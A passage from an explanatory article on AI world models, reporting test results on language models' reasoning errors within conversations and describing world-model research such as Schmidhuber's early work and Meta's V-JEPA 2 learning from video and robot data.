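On the handmade set, GPT-3.5 answered 71 per cent of questions correctly for both the original and the altered conversations, so the changes hadn't made the questions harder on average. But it got an original and all its altered versions right only 43 per cent of the time, and the best of the ten models managed 49 per cent. Some of that drop is expected because several answers all have to be right. GPT-3.5 also tended to answer no, and was right on 94 per cent of questions whose correct answer was no but only 53 per cent of those whose correct answer was yes.

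The main tests used GPT-3.5 and models of up to 16 billion parameters, far weaker than those behind current agents, so the scores are weak evidence of how Dots would do. But they do show a kind of error that reporting bias can't explain, because every fact the models needed was in the conversation. Further training on the synthetic conversations raised one eight-billion-parameter model's score from 49 to 59 per cent, which suggests that practice can reduce such errors without any new facts about the world.

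### Learning from video and action

Some researchers would rather build a world model directly than hope that one emerges from text. They use the term in a stricter sense. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, a world model predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on what an agent does. In simplified form,

next state ≈ f(current state, action).

Such a model needs to reproduce only what is useful for prediction and control. Llama 2's map of the world wouldn't qualify by itself, and Gurnee and Tegmark describe it as one ingredient of a fuller model. The Manhattan network comes closer, because it represents where each turn leads.

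The idea is older than large language models. The survey credits an early version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system a module that learned to predict the system's future inputs from its past inputs and actions. In 2018, he and David Ha trained neural networks to compress what an agent saw into a simpler form, predict how that form would change, and use the predictions to choose actions.

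LeCun, who thinks text contains too little about the physical world, has pursued this approach with video. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which his group released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. It predicts an abstract summary of the missing parts instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

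Sixty-two hours is very little, which suggests that the system had already learned much of what it needed to know about how objects behave from watching video. But picking up a cup is a small part of what people do with their hands, and a system that has learned only from video has no obvious way to learn tax law or what a colleague promised last week.

Video also has a reporting bias, because people film weddings more often than they film themselves washing up. The bias is weaker within each scene, since a camera pointed at the bride also records the floor. But a camera can't record force. A video of someone opening a stiff jar shows the hands turning but not how hard they grip, and a robot would have to measure that with sensors in its fingers.
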